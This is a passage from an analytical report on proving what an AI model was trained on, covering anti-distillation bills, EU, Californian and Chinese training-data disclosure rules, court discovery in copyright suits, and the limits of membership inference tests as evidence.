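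The provision on foreign models would have been harder to enforce. If a company trained one copy of a model on controlled chips and another on uncontrolled ones, the rule would have covered only the first, even though the two sets of weights could be practically the same. An inspector would again have needed records of how the company trained the model.

The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Under a policy statement it published the same day, a supplier may need a licence to provide advanced chips, or remote access to them, if it knows that a company based in China or certain other countries will use them to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This test depends on who is training the model and what the model is for, and the supplier has to judge both before training begins.

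### The argument over the distillation bills

Supporters see distillation as a way around the chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the House bill, argues that China can distil American models instead of training its own from scratch. IAPS adds that chips and distillation reinforce each other, because a company with more chips can make more use of the answers it collects. Both argue that distillation lets competitors benefit from expensive American research. The developers can close suspicious accounts, but Just Security points out that this does the Chinese labs little harm and that only the government can impose a serious penalty.

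Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek had about 150,000 exchanges with Claude while MiniMax had 13 million, yet DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China. Just Security also concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular lab, and cites this as a reason for the official assessment that the bills require. An assessment would be useful whatever it found, but the Senate bill would require Entity List additions just 30 days after it is due, even if distillation had helped the company very little.

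Another argument for the bills is that existing law leaves a gap, for reasons Sokhansanj explains. Copyright is little use to developers because it protects AI outputs only where a human contributed enough of the authorship. Trade secret law doesn't protect a chatbot's ordinary answers, because anyone with an account can get them. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally doesn't cover breaches of a chatbot's terms of use, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that it applies to people who access information they aren't allowed to see, not to people who misuse information they are allowed to see.

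A company that uses fake accounts to return after a developer has banned it may be breaking the law against hacking. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions under that law for defendants who had used other people's credentials to get protected records from a public website. Sokhansanj would focus on this kind of deception, not on distillation itself.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports the House bill but objects that it turns private contracts into public law. Terms of service vary between companies, change often and prohibit plenty of harmless conduct. Under the bills, a developer could widen the reach of federal sanctions by editing its terms.

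In defense of the condition on terms of use, the terms must specifically prohibit training on outputs, and the law often lets owners decide who may use their property. But the conditions on access controls and false credentials already cover the campaigns that prompted the bills. The condition on terms of use mainly adds foreign customers who signed up honestly and then broke a contract, and a developer can sue those customers or close their accounts. Maldonado's alternative, requiring both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction, would lose little and avoid this problem.

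It would also do more to protect ordinary research. Suppose a university group in Toronto overlooks a clause in an American chatbot's terms, trains a small model on 2,000 of its answers, and publishes the results. The group meets the definition of an attacker. The Senate bill has "Large-scale" in its title but sets no minimum scale, so if officials identified the group, they would have to put it on the Entity List unless the President granted a waiver. Officials would almost certainly ignore such a case, and both bills exempt training that the model's owner permits. But that exemption lets the owner decide which research on its model is lawful. Maldonado wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing, and supporters of the bills would give up little by agreeing to it.

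Maldonado's other main concern is that much of the evidence behind the public list would come from American developers, who compete with the companies they accuse. Just Security replies that existing sanctions often rest on undisclosed evidence, so a public list with regular reports to Congress would be an improvement. But neither the list nor the reports would necessarily let outsiders check a particular accusation. Maldonado proposes a public summary of the evidence for each listing. The summary could describe the pattern of queries and how officials linked the accounts to the company, without revealing developers' detection methods.

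IAPS wants Congress to go further and treat anyone identified under the bill as having engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft, which would allow sanctions under another statute. This would also remove the need to prove that the company had obtained a secret. Sokhansanj warns that treating distillation as trade secret theft could spread to private lawsuits and give the largest developers a new right to stop others from learning from their models, even though those developers trained on other people's work themselves. Congress could punish fake accounts and ban evasion directly, and the developers' logs are much better evidence of those acts than of theft.

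## Documents: disclosure duties, sworn reports and court discovery

A developer's records are the most direct evidence of what went into a model. They include download logs, dataset licences and the configuration files that specify which folders a training run reads. A law can require the developer to publish a description of its data, a regulator can demand a private report, and a court can order the developer to show its files to the opposing party. The disclosure rules in the table differ in how much information they require and whether anyone checks it.

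| Rule | What the developer must describe | Who reads it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Main datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains, other sources in general terms | The public | The AI Office checks the form, not individual works |
| California's AB 2013 | A "high-level summary" covering twelve topics | The public | The Act names nobody |
| S. 232, section 3 (a bill) | All data behind a pricing algorithm, with sources and collection methods | Federal officials, in confidence | The same officials |
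| China's 2023 measures and 2025 standard | Sources, scale and types of data, backed by licences, contracts and collection records | Regulators | The provider samples its own data, and regulators may inspect |

### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including an openly released one, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The provider ticks a size range for each type of data, names its large public datasets, describes its private ones, lists web domains it scraped and states whether it used its customers' data. It must also name any general-purpose models on the market whose outputs it trained on. This could help in a dispute over distillation, but a company that distilled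 a model in secret is unlikely to name it.

The template leaves out a great deal, partly to protect trade secrets. For text, the middle size range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest dataset in it could be ten thousand times the size of the smallest. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting such broad ranges instead of precise figures.

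Providers can leave small datasets unnamed. Suppose a provider trains on free public text datasets totalling 10 trillion tokens. The template requires it to name only "large" datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of that total, or 300 billion tokens. A freely downloadable collection of 100,000 pirated novels, at 100,000 tokens each, comes to only 10 billion tokens, so the provider could cover it with a general description of its smaller datasets.

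The provider lists the top 10% of the domains its own crawlers scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out that this covers only the most relevant domains. If a large company scraped a million domains, 900,000 would go unlisted, so a small publisher that doesn't find its site on the list still can't tell whether it was scraped.

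The domain list also leaves out pages that reached the provider through Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, because the template treats the archive as a public dataset. A publisher can look up its own pages in the archive's index, but it can't tell which of them the provider kept after filtering. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain.

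### One summary, read by three people

SpeakLeash, an open collaboration project, published a summary of the training content for its Polish language model, Bielik v3 11B Instruct. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) examined it and four other documents in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The summary mentions legal and administrative material from Poland and the EU, and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two languages spoken in Poland.

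Someone who writes for the Kashubian Wikipedia can therefore learn that the project used pages from it, but not whether a given article was among them. A Warsaw newspaper can learn much less, because Bielik is a modified version of a model from the French company Mistral, and a provider that modifies someone else's model has to describe only the data it added. To learn about the original model's training data, the newspaper needs Mistral's summary, which Blankvoort and colleagues could not find in January 2026. If the original model was on the EU market before August 2025, Mistral has until August 2027 to publish the summary.

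A regulator can see that the form is partly defective, because its list of public datasets refers readers to outside papers for information that belongs in the summary. The regulator can ask SpeakLeash to correct that, but could not tell from the form whether SpeakLeash had left out a dataset altogether.

The form gives a rival developer some idea of which sources help with Polish legal text, but not the exact mix of sources, because the template does not ask for it.

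### How complete the summaries are, and the first enforcement

Blankvoort and colleagues scored each document against 242 criteria, grouped under transparency (how clearly and fully it gives the information) and usefulness (whether people can act on it). The document for Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Bielik's scored 88% and 71%. A file accompanying Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. In response to a question about public data, Microsoft stated in the file that it follows the laws on personal information. Microsoft hadn't labelled this file as its EU summary, so the low scores may partly reflect a document written for another purpose.

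These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, and a summary can score high while disclosing very little. Bria AI's summary for its Bria 3.2 model scored 87% and 95%. It says the model was trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires a "yes" and the type of content but not the licensors' names. The summary therefore implies that Bria didn't use the work of an artist who never licensed it, but gives that artist no way to check.

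In January 2026 the researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, and 20 models without one that the lab thought should have had one. The blogger Maynard found that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI were still describing their data in a paragraph of prose, and attributed this mainly to the longer deadline for older models. The longer deadline can't explain the missing summary for Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out after August 2025.

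The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright compliance, including developers that had published no summary or had ignored informal enquiries. A company that ignores a formal request faces a second one and then a fine. The fine for failing to publish a proper summary can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

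The AI Office can also ask for a fuller technical file under another part of Article 53, covering where the data came from and how the provider selected it. But under the Commission's notice, the Office will not check whether a provider used specific content. Rights holders must still prove in national courts that the provider used their work and infringed their rights, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains.

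### California's summary and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems made available to Californians since the start of 2022. The law firm Davis+Gilbert's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* (2026) lists the twelve topics that developers must disclose. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, the approximate number of data points, and the dates when they collected the data and first used it. They must also say whether they bought or licensed any of the data and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

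Some of these questions have only one plausible answer. Nearly every large collection of web pages contains copyrighted text, so a novelist can't learn from a truthful "yes" whether it includes a particular novel. The dates are more useful because they can rule a work out. If a developer stopped collecting images in June 2024, a drawing that first appeared that August was not among them. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know about Grok, xAI's chatbot. The summary might include a dataset's source and collection period, but the Act doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

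OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted documents of varying detail by the first day. Davis+Gilbert notes that the Act sets no penalty or enforcement mechanism, so the state might have to rely on its general law against unfair competition.

xAI sued in December 2025, calling the Act a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January it asked the court to suspend enforcement, arguing that the Act was too vague and made it share valuable data without compensation. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not find the Act constitutional, only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's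 appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later.

CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), which supports the Act, objects that xAI is claiming other people's data and works as its own secret. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a list of data sources could be valuable in the same way as a list of suppliers, which can be a trade secret even though the suppliers are independent businesses. xAI's bigger difficulty is that the Act requires only a high-level summary, which a developer can write without revealing much. This helps California defend the Act, but it also makes the summaries poor evidence of what a model was trained on.

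### A sworn report to officials

Section 3 of S. 232, the U.S. Senate bill on pricing algorithms, would require a more useful document. After a written request from the FTC or the Attorney General, a firm that uses or distributes a pricing algorithm would have 30 days to describe all the data the algorithm uses, including its training data. The firm would have to list every source and state how and how often it collected the data. Its chief executive or an officer of similar authority would certify the report under penalty of perjury.

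The report would also have to disclose any change to the algorithm between the request and the certification. This would make it harder for a vendor to replace a tainted model with a clean one and describe only the clean one.

If Harbour Homes persuaded the FTC to investigate the software company that may have its leases, the report could settle whether the company trained on them. Harbour would probably not see the report, since the bill makes such reports confidential and exempts them from freedom of information requests. Officials could use the reports in an investigation or a trial, and ask the government's standards agency for help understanding them.

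A landlord that only subscribes to the software would have to describe training data it has never seen. It could pass on what the vendor had told it, and it would have to identify the vendor, and officials could then send the vendor a separate request. But perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, and the bill doesn't require anyone to keep training records before a request arrives. A vendor that kept poor records could therefore honestly swear to an incomplete account.

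### China's lawful-source rule

Article 7 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, requires providers to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property and personal information. Under Article 19, regulators can inspect a provider and make it explain the source, scale and type of its data. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

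The Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025 requires a provider to have a licence or other authorisation for an open dataset, a valid contract for a dataset it buys, and collection records for pages it scrapes. The provider must not scrape pages that a site's robots.txt file disallows. These documents bear directly on the data's legal status, which the EU and California summaries barely address.

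The standard also requires sampling checks. Manual checks must cover at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass. If the provider uses keywords or classifiers, the sample must be at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

Sampling suits the standard's main purpose of keeping banned content out of the training data, but it is a poor way to check where the data came from. Although the standard lists intellectual property infringement among its risks, a person reading a sampled paragraph usually can't tell whether the provider had permission to use it.

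The problem is worse for any one rights holder. If 400 Harbour leases were among ten million items, a random sample of 4,000 would miss all of them about 85% of the time. Finding one would matter little, because the data still passes with up to 160 failed items in the sample.

### Inspection under a court order

American courts can get much closer to the data through discovery. In this process, each side in a civil lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, question its employees under oath and ask it to admit facts. A protective order usually limits who may see trade secrets, often to outside lawyers and experts.

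In September 2024, OpenAI and the authors suing it in California agreed on terms for inspecting the company's training data. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet access, and could not bring recording devices into the room.

In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI set up two virtual machines on which the newspapers' experts could search its training data. On 14 November 2024, after the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names, and the newspapers told the court that without these they could not use the recovered material to work out where OpenAI had used their articles in its models. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested,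 and denied that any files were lost.

Losing folder names can matter because newspapers often use file paths to connect an article on a company's disk to a particular training run. Configuration files or an engineer's testimony can also make that connection.

Discovery can also help when the data is gone. In 2022, before any of these lawsuits, OpenAI deleted two book datasets that the authors believe came from the pirate library Library Genesis. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over internal messages about why it deleted them. Those messages might show what the files contained and whether anybody worried about their origin.

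The main fair use rulings so far have rested on documentary evidence. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the court in *Bartz*, which ended in a settlement, relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model's behaviour. They expect later disputes to be harder, and assume that the judge cannot see the training data at all. The OpenAI cases suggest that this assumption is too pessimistic for a well-funded plaintiff in an American court. It is more realistic for an author who can't pay experts to search for 150 hours, or who has to sue in Europe.

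European courts can also order a company to produce evidence, but the claimant generally has to present reasonable evidence first and specify what is missing, so a publisher may need the training records to meet the conditions for obtaining them. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice to treat the questions about training in *Like Company v. Google*, the Hungarian case about chatbot answers, as hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. The opinion does not bind the Court, but it shows how a lack of records can keep a legal question from being answered.

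### Presuming use when the records are missing

Several proposals would move the burden of proof to the developer. A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would have courts presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if an indication from the system's development, deployment or outputs made this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption.

The European Parliament voted on AI and copyright on 10 March 2026, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). Its resolution, which is not law, asks the Commission for a presumption of use against providers that have not met their transparency duties. The Commission was collecting views on AI and copyright until 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

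The TRAIN Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that it used their works. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the works.

American courts already have a limited version of this power under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A judge may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party had a duty to preserve the evidence and meant to deprive its opponent of it. The duty begins when a party should expect a lawsuit, so a developer that routinely deletes its training data before then is largely safe from this presumption.

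The French presumption seems too easy to trigger. A chatbot that can recount the plot of a novel may have learned it from reviews, and a court might still find this a plausible indication that the developer used the book. Failure to answer a subpoena is a better trigger, because the developer controls whether it answers. The developer can also rebut the presumption easily if it kept a searchable copy of its training text, but if it kept nothing, it has to prove that it didn't use the work, which is close to impossible.

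Such a presumption therefore works mainly as a duty to keep records, and it is fairest to developers who know about the duty before they train. The EU template lets providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 leave gaps, with an explanation, where they can't recover the information despite their best efforts. A presumption should make the same allowance. It should also cover only inclusion in the training data, leaving the developer free to argue that it had a licence or that an exception applied.

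### Secrecy, cost and false statements

Trade secrecy is a good reason not to publish every source, but a much weaker reason to keep records from everyone. Matulionyte's *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* examines full publication, summaries and certification, and concludes that each may suit some datasets but not others. For web pages, the most promising compromise may be the lookup the Commission recommends, in which a provider says on request whether it scraped a particular site. Telling the owner of a small website reveals almost nothing to competitors. A rival could rebuild the whole list by asking about a million sites, but the provider could prevent this by answering only people who prove they control the site. The Commission could reasonably make this lookup compulsory.

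Cost is not a convincing objection to the summaries. A Swiss public initiative produced the best early one, and Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to do the same. Records of individual documents would cost more, but developers already run every document through software that filters the data and removes duplicates, so logging which ones they keep should add only modestly to the cost.

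False statements are the hardest problem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares the reasoning behind these disclosure laws to that behind nutrition labels. A laboratory can check a biscuit's sugar content against its label, but the AI Office has said it won't check whether a provider used specific content. An employee is more likely to expose a false statement, and the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Cryptographic records made during training could also make later tampering detectable.

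Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that these mandates cannot create accountability while the practices and reasoning behind AI systems stay hidden. The contents of the dataset matter more than Orr's argument suggests when a law regulates what a model may be trained on. But an accurate summary could list a million books without revealing that the developer pirated them. The download log and the engineers' messages would reveal this, and getting them currently usually requires a lawsuit.

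## Membership inference: testing whether an item was in the training data

If a developer has deleted its records or refuses to hand them over, an outsider may still be able to test the model. Membership inference is a statistical test that uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given item was in its training data. Training usually lowers a model's error slightly more on the texts it was trained on than on similar texts it wasn't, and testers look for that difference. Researchers first developed these tests to study privacy leaks, which is why they call them "attacks", and later proposed them as evidence in copyright disputes.

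At best, such a test establishes inclusion, not the legal status of the data.

### From a score to a verdict

The simplest test uses the model's loss on a text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss measures how badly it predicted the tokens that actually came next:

loss(x) = −(1/*n*) × [log p(t<sub>1</sub>) + log p(t<sub>2</sub> | t<sub>1</sub>) + … + log p(t<sub>n</sub> | t<sub>1</sub> … t<sub>n−1</sub>)]

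Here *n* is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, given the tokens before it. If a phrase has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. The tester chooses a threshold and reports any text with a lower loss as used in training.

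This test can give the wrong answer because loss also depends on how predictable a text is. Almost any model will have a low loss on "the tenant shall pay the rent on the first day of each month", because thousands of leases contain something like it. A Harbour Homes lease with odd wording might have a high loss even in a model trained on it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared several corrections. One subtracts the loss of a second "reference" model on the same text. Another divides the loss by the text's compressed size, since repetitive text compresses well. A third compares the loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered copies, and a fourth averages the loss over only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability.

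The likelihood-ratio test, or LiRA, makes a more careful correction. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced it. The tester trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that some of them see the disputed text and others don't. The tester then records each model's loss on the text, fits a bell curve to each of the two groups, and checks which curve better explains the score of the model under investigation:

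ratio(x) = p(score | model trained with x) / p(score | model trained without x)

Suppose the reference models trained with a lease average a loss of 2.0 on it, those trained without it average 2.2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the disputed model's loss is 1.95, the likelihood ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence that it was trained on the lease. If its loss is 2.1, halfway between the averages, the ratio is 1 and the test gives no evidence either way.

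According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), reliable estimates typically require dozens of reference models trained under matching conditions, which takes too much compute to be practical for large models. Some versions reduce the compute by training only reference models whose data excludes the text being tested, or by using only one or two reference models.

### What a positive result is worth

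Carlini and colleagues argued that researchers should judge membership inference tests by how many training items they catch at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, rather than by average accuracy. Most earlier tests did badly by this standard.

Suppose a test flags 10% of the items that were in the training data and 1% of those that were not. A positive result is then ten times as likely for an item that was used, so it multiplies the odds of use by ten. If the other evidence put the probability of use at 50%, a positive result raises the odds from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. If the other evidence put it at 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%.

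The same positive result could therefore win a civil case for an author who also has a suggestive download log, but be very weak evidence for a company that tests a million works and sues over the hits. A negative result is weak evidence in both situations, because the test misses 90% of the items that were used in training. If the probability of use was 50% before the test, a negative result lowers it only to about 48%.

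These calculations take the 10% and the 1% as known. Much of the research since 2024 has been about whether anyone can know them.

### How the early high scores collapsed

Researchers often summarise a test's performance by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen item from the training data a higher score than a randomly chosen item that was not in the training data. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect test 1. Around 2023 and 2024, several papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 on large language models.

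Researchers testing membership inference needed texts that a model had definitely not been trained on, and the easy solution was to use texts written after its training ended. For example, WikiMIA, a popular dataset, combines Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 with pages from 2023 onwards. The two groups therefore differ in age as well as in whether the developer used them.

Duan and colleagues avoided this problem with Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public and has a matching test set that the developers held back. They ran five tests on models with up to 12 billion weights. Except on computer code, no test had an AUC above 0.6. The best result on Wikipedia pages was 0.579. When they replaced the held-back pages with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards, the AUC for the same test on the same model rose to 0.796, so the improvement must have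 come from the choice of texts outside the training data.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) wrote "blind" classifiers, which never query a model. At a 5% false positive rate on WikiMIA, the best published test identified 43.2% of the training texts, a script that only looked for dates identified 52.3%, and a classifier based on which words each text contained identified 94.7%. Blind classifiers beat the best reported test on all eight datasets the researchers tried, including some whose creators had worked hard to remove differences between the training texts and the others. In a dataset that compared scientific papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", a model released that month, or a formatting tag for a conference with a March deadline.

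Some of the margins were tiny, such as 2.7% against 2.5% in the comparison of February and March papers, but a blind classifier doesn't need a large margin. If it can sort the texts better than chance without the model, nobody can attribute a test's success on those texts to the model's training.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *SoK* and found that flawed evaluations were widespread. They counted at least ten new testing methods in 2024 alone, and their inventors had evaluated most of them on data collected after the fact. A simple word-based classifier often outperformed the published tests on the six datasets the reviewers checked.

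Better benchmarks have since confirmed the weaker results. *CheckMIABench* (2026) uses the order in which Pythia models were trained on their data. It takes a saved copy of the model from partway through training and compares texts used before that point with texts used after it. Blind classifiers cannot tell the two groups apart, and existing tests have only limited success. One test did 2.5 times as well as chance on the smallest model, but its advantage shrank on larger ones.

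Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the real signal is so faint. First, developers train large models on enormous datasets and usually go through most of the data only about once, so each text leaves little trace. Second, the texts held back from training overlap with the training data. More than 30% of seven-word sequences in the held-back Wikipedia and arXiv texts also appeared somewhere in the training data.

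### Stronger tests, and tests that need only text

These studies did not establish whether the signal was absent or whether tests that used little computing power were too weak to detect it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a great deal of computing power to investigate this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each attack in their main experiments.

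LiRA clearly beat chance, but under ordinary training conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so a plaintiff would gain little by paying for more of them. Training repeatedly on the same data made more difference, raising the AUC for one model from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

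The results for individual texts are more troubling for a court than the averages. For many texts in the training data, LiRA had close to a 50% chance of correctly reporting that they had been used, and its answer could change with the random order of the data. Two developers could therefore train on the same book and get opposite results. In one experiment, half of the texts tested had been in the training data, but 287 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores had not.

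The researchers also tried to extract the 713 texts in that group that had been used in training. The easiest one to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A positive membership test is therefore poor evidence that a model has retained a text. It would not have helped GEMA show that OpenAI's model contained its lyrics, and it would not show that a chatbot can reveal the health records in its training data.

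*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also found that researchers had overstated LiRA's effectiveness. When developers use standard techniques against overfitting and few of the tested items were in the training data, the share of positive results that are correct falls well below the near-perfect figures in earlier work. LiRA's scores still rank items usefully, so the paper recommends it more for ranking items than for singling out a few.

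All these tests need the probabilities a model gives to each token, which many commercial services don't reveal. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only the model's text output. The tester gives the model the opening of a document and asks it many times to continue. For each answer, the tester measures how much of the real continuation consists of word sequences that also appear in the answer, then combines the results, for example by taking the highest. A high score suggests that the document was in the training data.

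On WikiMIA, this test reached an AUC of 0.64 for a version of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for an earlier method that also used only text. But Das and colleagues could largely separate WikiMIA's presumed training texts from the others without any model. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and built a harder dataset from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. This removes differences in topic, but the texts they presume were used in training are still the older ones. They also found that newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to test, which they see as good for privacy, though it also makes it harder for an author to find out whether a developer used a book.

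### A controlled experiment on OLMo 2

The cleanest evidence so far is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026). The paper studied OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, built by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The institute has published the model's data, code and copies saved during training, so the researchers could re-run an entire 50-billion-token training stage with a small change.

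The experiment used 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how predictable they already were to the model. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. Everything else stayed the same as in the institute's own run. That run therefore shows almost exactly how the model would have behaved without the added documents, which is a better comparison than any plaintiff is likely to have.

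The main results concern 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, with one document from each pair added once. In 85.4% of pairs, the added document became more predictable relative to its partner. Training on a document once does leave a trace, then, and the average effect was far too large to be chance. The AUC depended mostly on what the tester could compare the model with:

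| Comparison model | Who could have it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None, using the loss alone | Anyone who can see token probabilities | 0.519 |
| The public copy saved before this stage of training | Anyone, if the developer released one | 0.603 |
| A run with the same recipe and data in a different order | Someone with the full recipe, the data and enough computing power | 0.745 |
| The matching run without the added documents | Nobody outside an experiment | 0.767 |

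Even with the best comparison, the main test detected only 3.8% of added documents at a 1% false positive rate. A refined score that allows for random variation between tokens detected 8.8%. If half the documents under suspicion were used in training, 79% of the main test's positive results would be correct. That figure falls to 17% if 5% were used, and to below 1% if 0.2% were used, which is close to the share of the training data the researchers replaced.

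When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the main test detected 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The posts are short and often formulaic, as Harbour's leases might be. But to benefit from this, Harbour would need similar leases that it knew the vendor had not used, and a model nearly identical to the vendor's.

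The test also worked better on text that was repeated in the training data. It caught about 6% of scientific papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. These figures are rough, since each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs, but they suggest that a much-copied bestseller is easier to detect than an obscure report. After the institute's usual further training turned the model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

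The most awkward finding for plaintiffs is that adding thousands of scientific papers to the training data also made the model better at predicting papers that were left out. The log-probability per token rose by 0.042 for the papers left out, and being added raised it by only a further 0.023. Similarly, if a developer trained a model on hundreds of other novels in the same genre as a novelist's book, a test comparing the new model with an older one could find a clear improvement on that book, mostly because of the other novels.

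Traces that are each too faint to identify a document can together show that a model was trained on a collection, and 13 matched pairs were usually enough to detect this.

### Near-duplicates

A news agency's report may appear on fifty websites with different headlines and small cuts. If a developer trained on one version, a test on another version may come out positive. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests often flag items that were not in the training data but closely resemble items that were. They described how a developer could embarrass an auditor in front of a jury by demonstrating these false positives.

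*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of near-duplicates by separating four cases: the training data contains the exact text, a near-duplicate of it, both, or neither. A normal test compares "exact text only" with "neither", so the tester sets the false positive rate without accounting for near-duplicates.

One experiment tested LiRA, a membership inference method, on a language model with 2.8 billion weights that had been further trained on selected versions from 200 families of near-duplicate news articles. LiRA worked almost perfectly when there were no near-duplicates. But when the model had trained on a near-duplicate but not the article itself, LiRA wrongly identified the article as training data 99.7% of the time, although the test was set for a false positive rate of 1%. The false positive rate for articles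 with no near-duplicates stayed between 1% and 2%, so the test otherwise worked as intended. On a set of Wikipedia passages, near-duplicates raised the error rate from 1.4% to 81%.

Removing duplicates before training did not solve the problem. The researchers ran a common deduplication program, which removes only texts above a chosen level of similarity, and retrained the model. Among the families that survived deduplication, false positive rates were still 92% or more, this time at a nominal rate of 5%. Paraphrases that shared few words with the original had a false positive rate of about 10%.

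The overall false positive rate depends on how common near-duplicates are:

actual rate = (1 − *s*) × (rate without near-duplicates) + *s* × (rate with near-duplicates)

Here *s* is the share of unused texts that have a near-duplicate in the training data. If *s* is only 10%, the test in the news experiment has a false positive rate of about 11%, not the nominal 1%. For a story known to have run on fifty websites, the rate is close to 99.7%.

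These numbers come from further training on a relatively small dataset, which leaves a much stronger trace than the main training of a large model. A weaker test would raise fewer false alarms on near-duplicates, but it would also catch fewer of the texts that were used. The value of a positive result depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, and near-duplicates can push that ratio towards 1.

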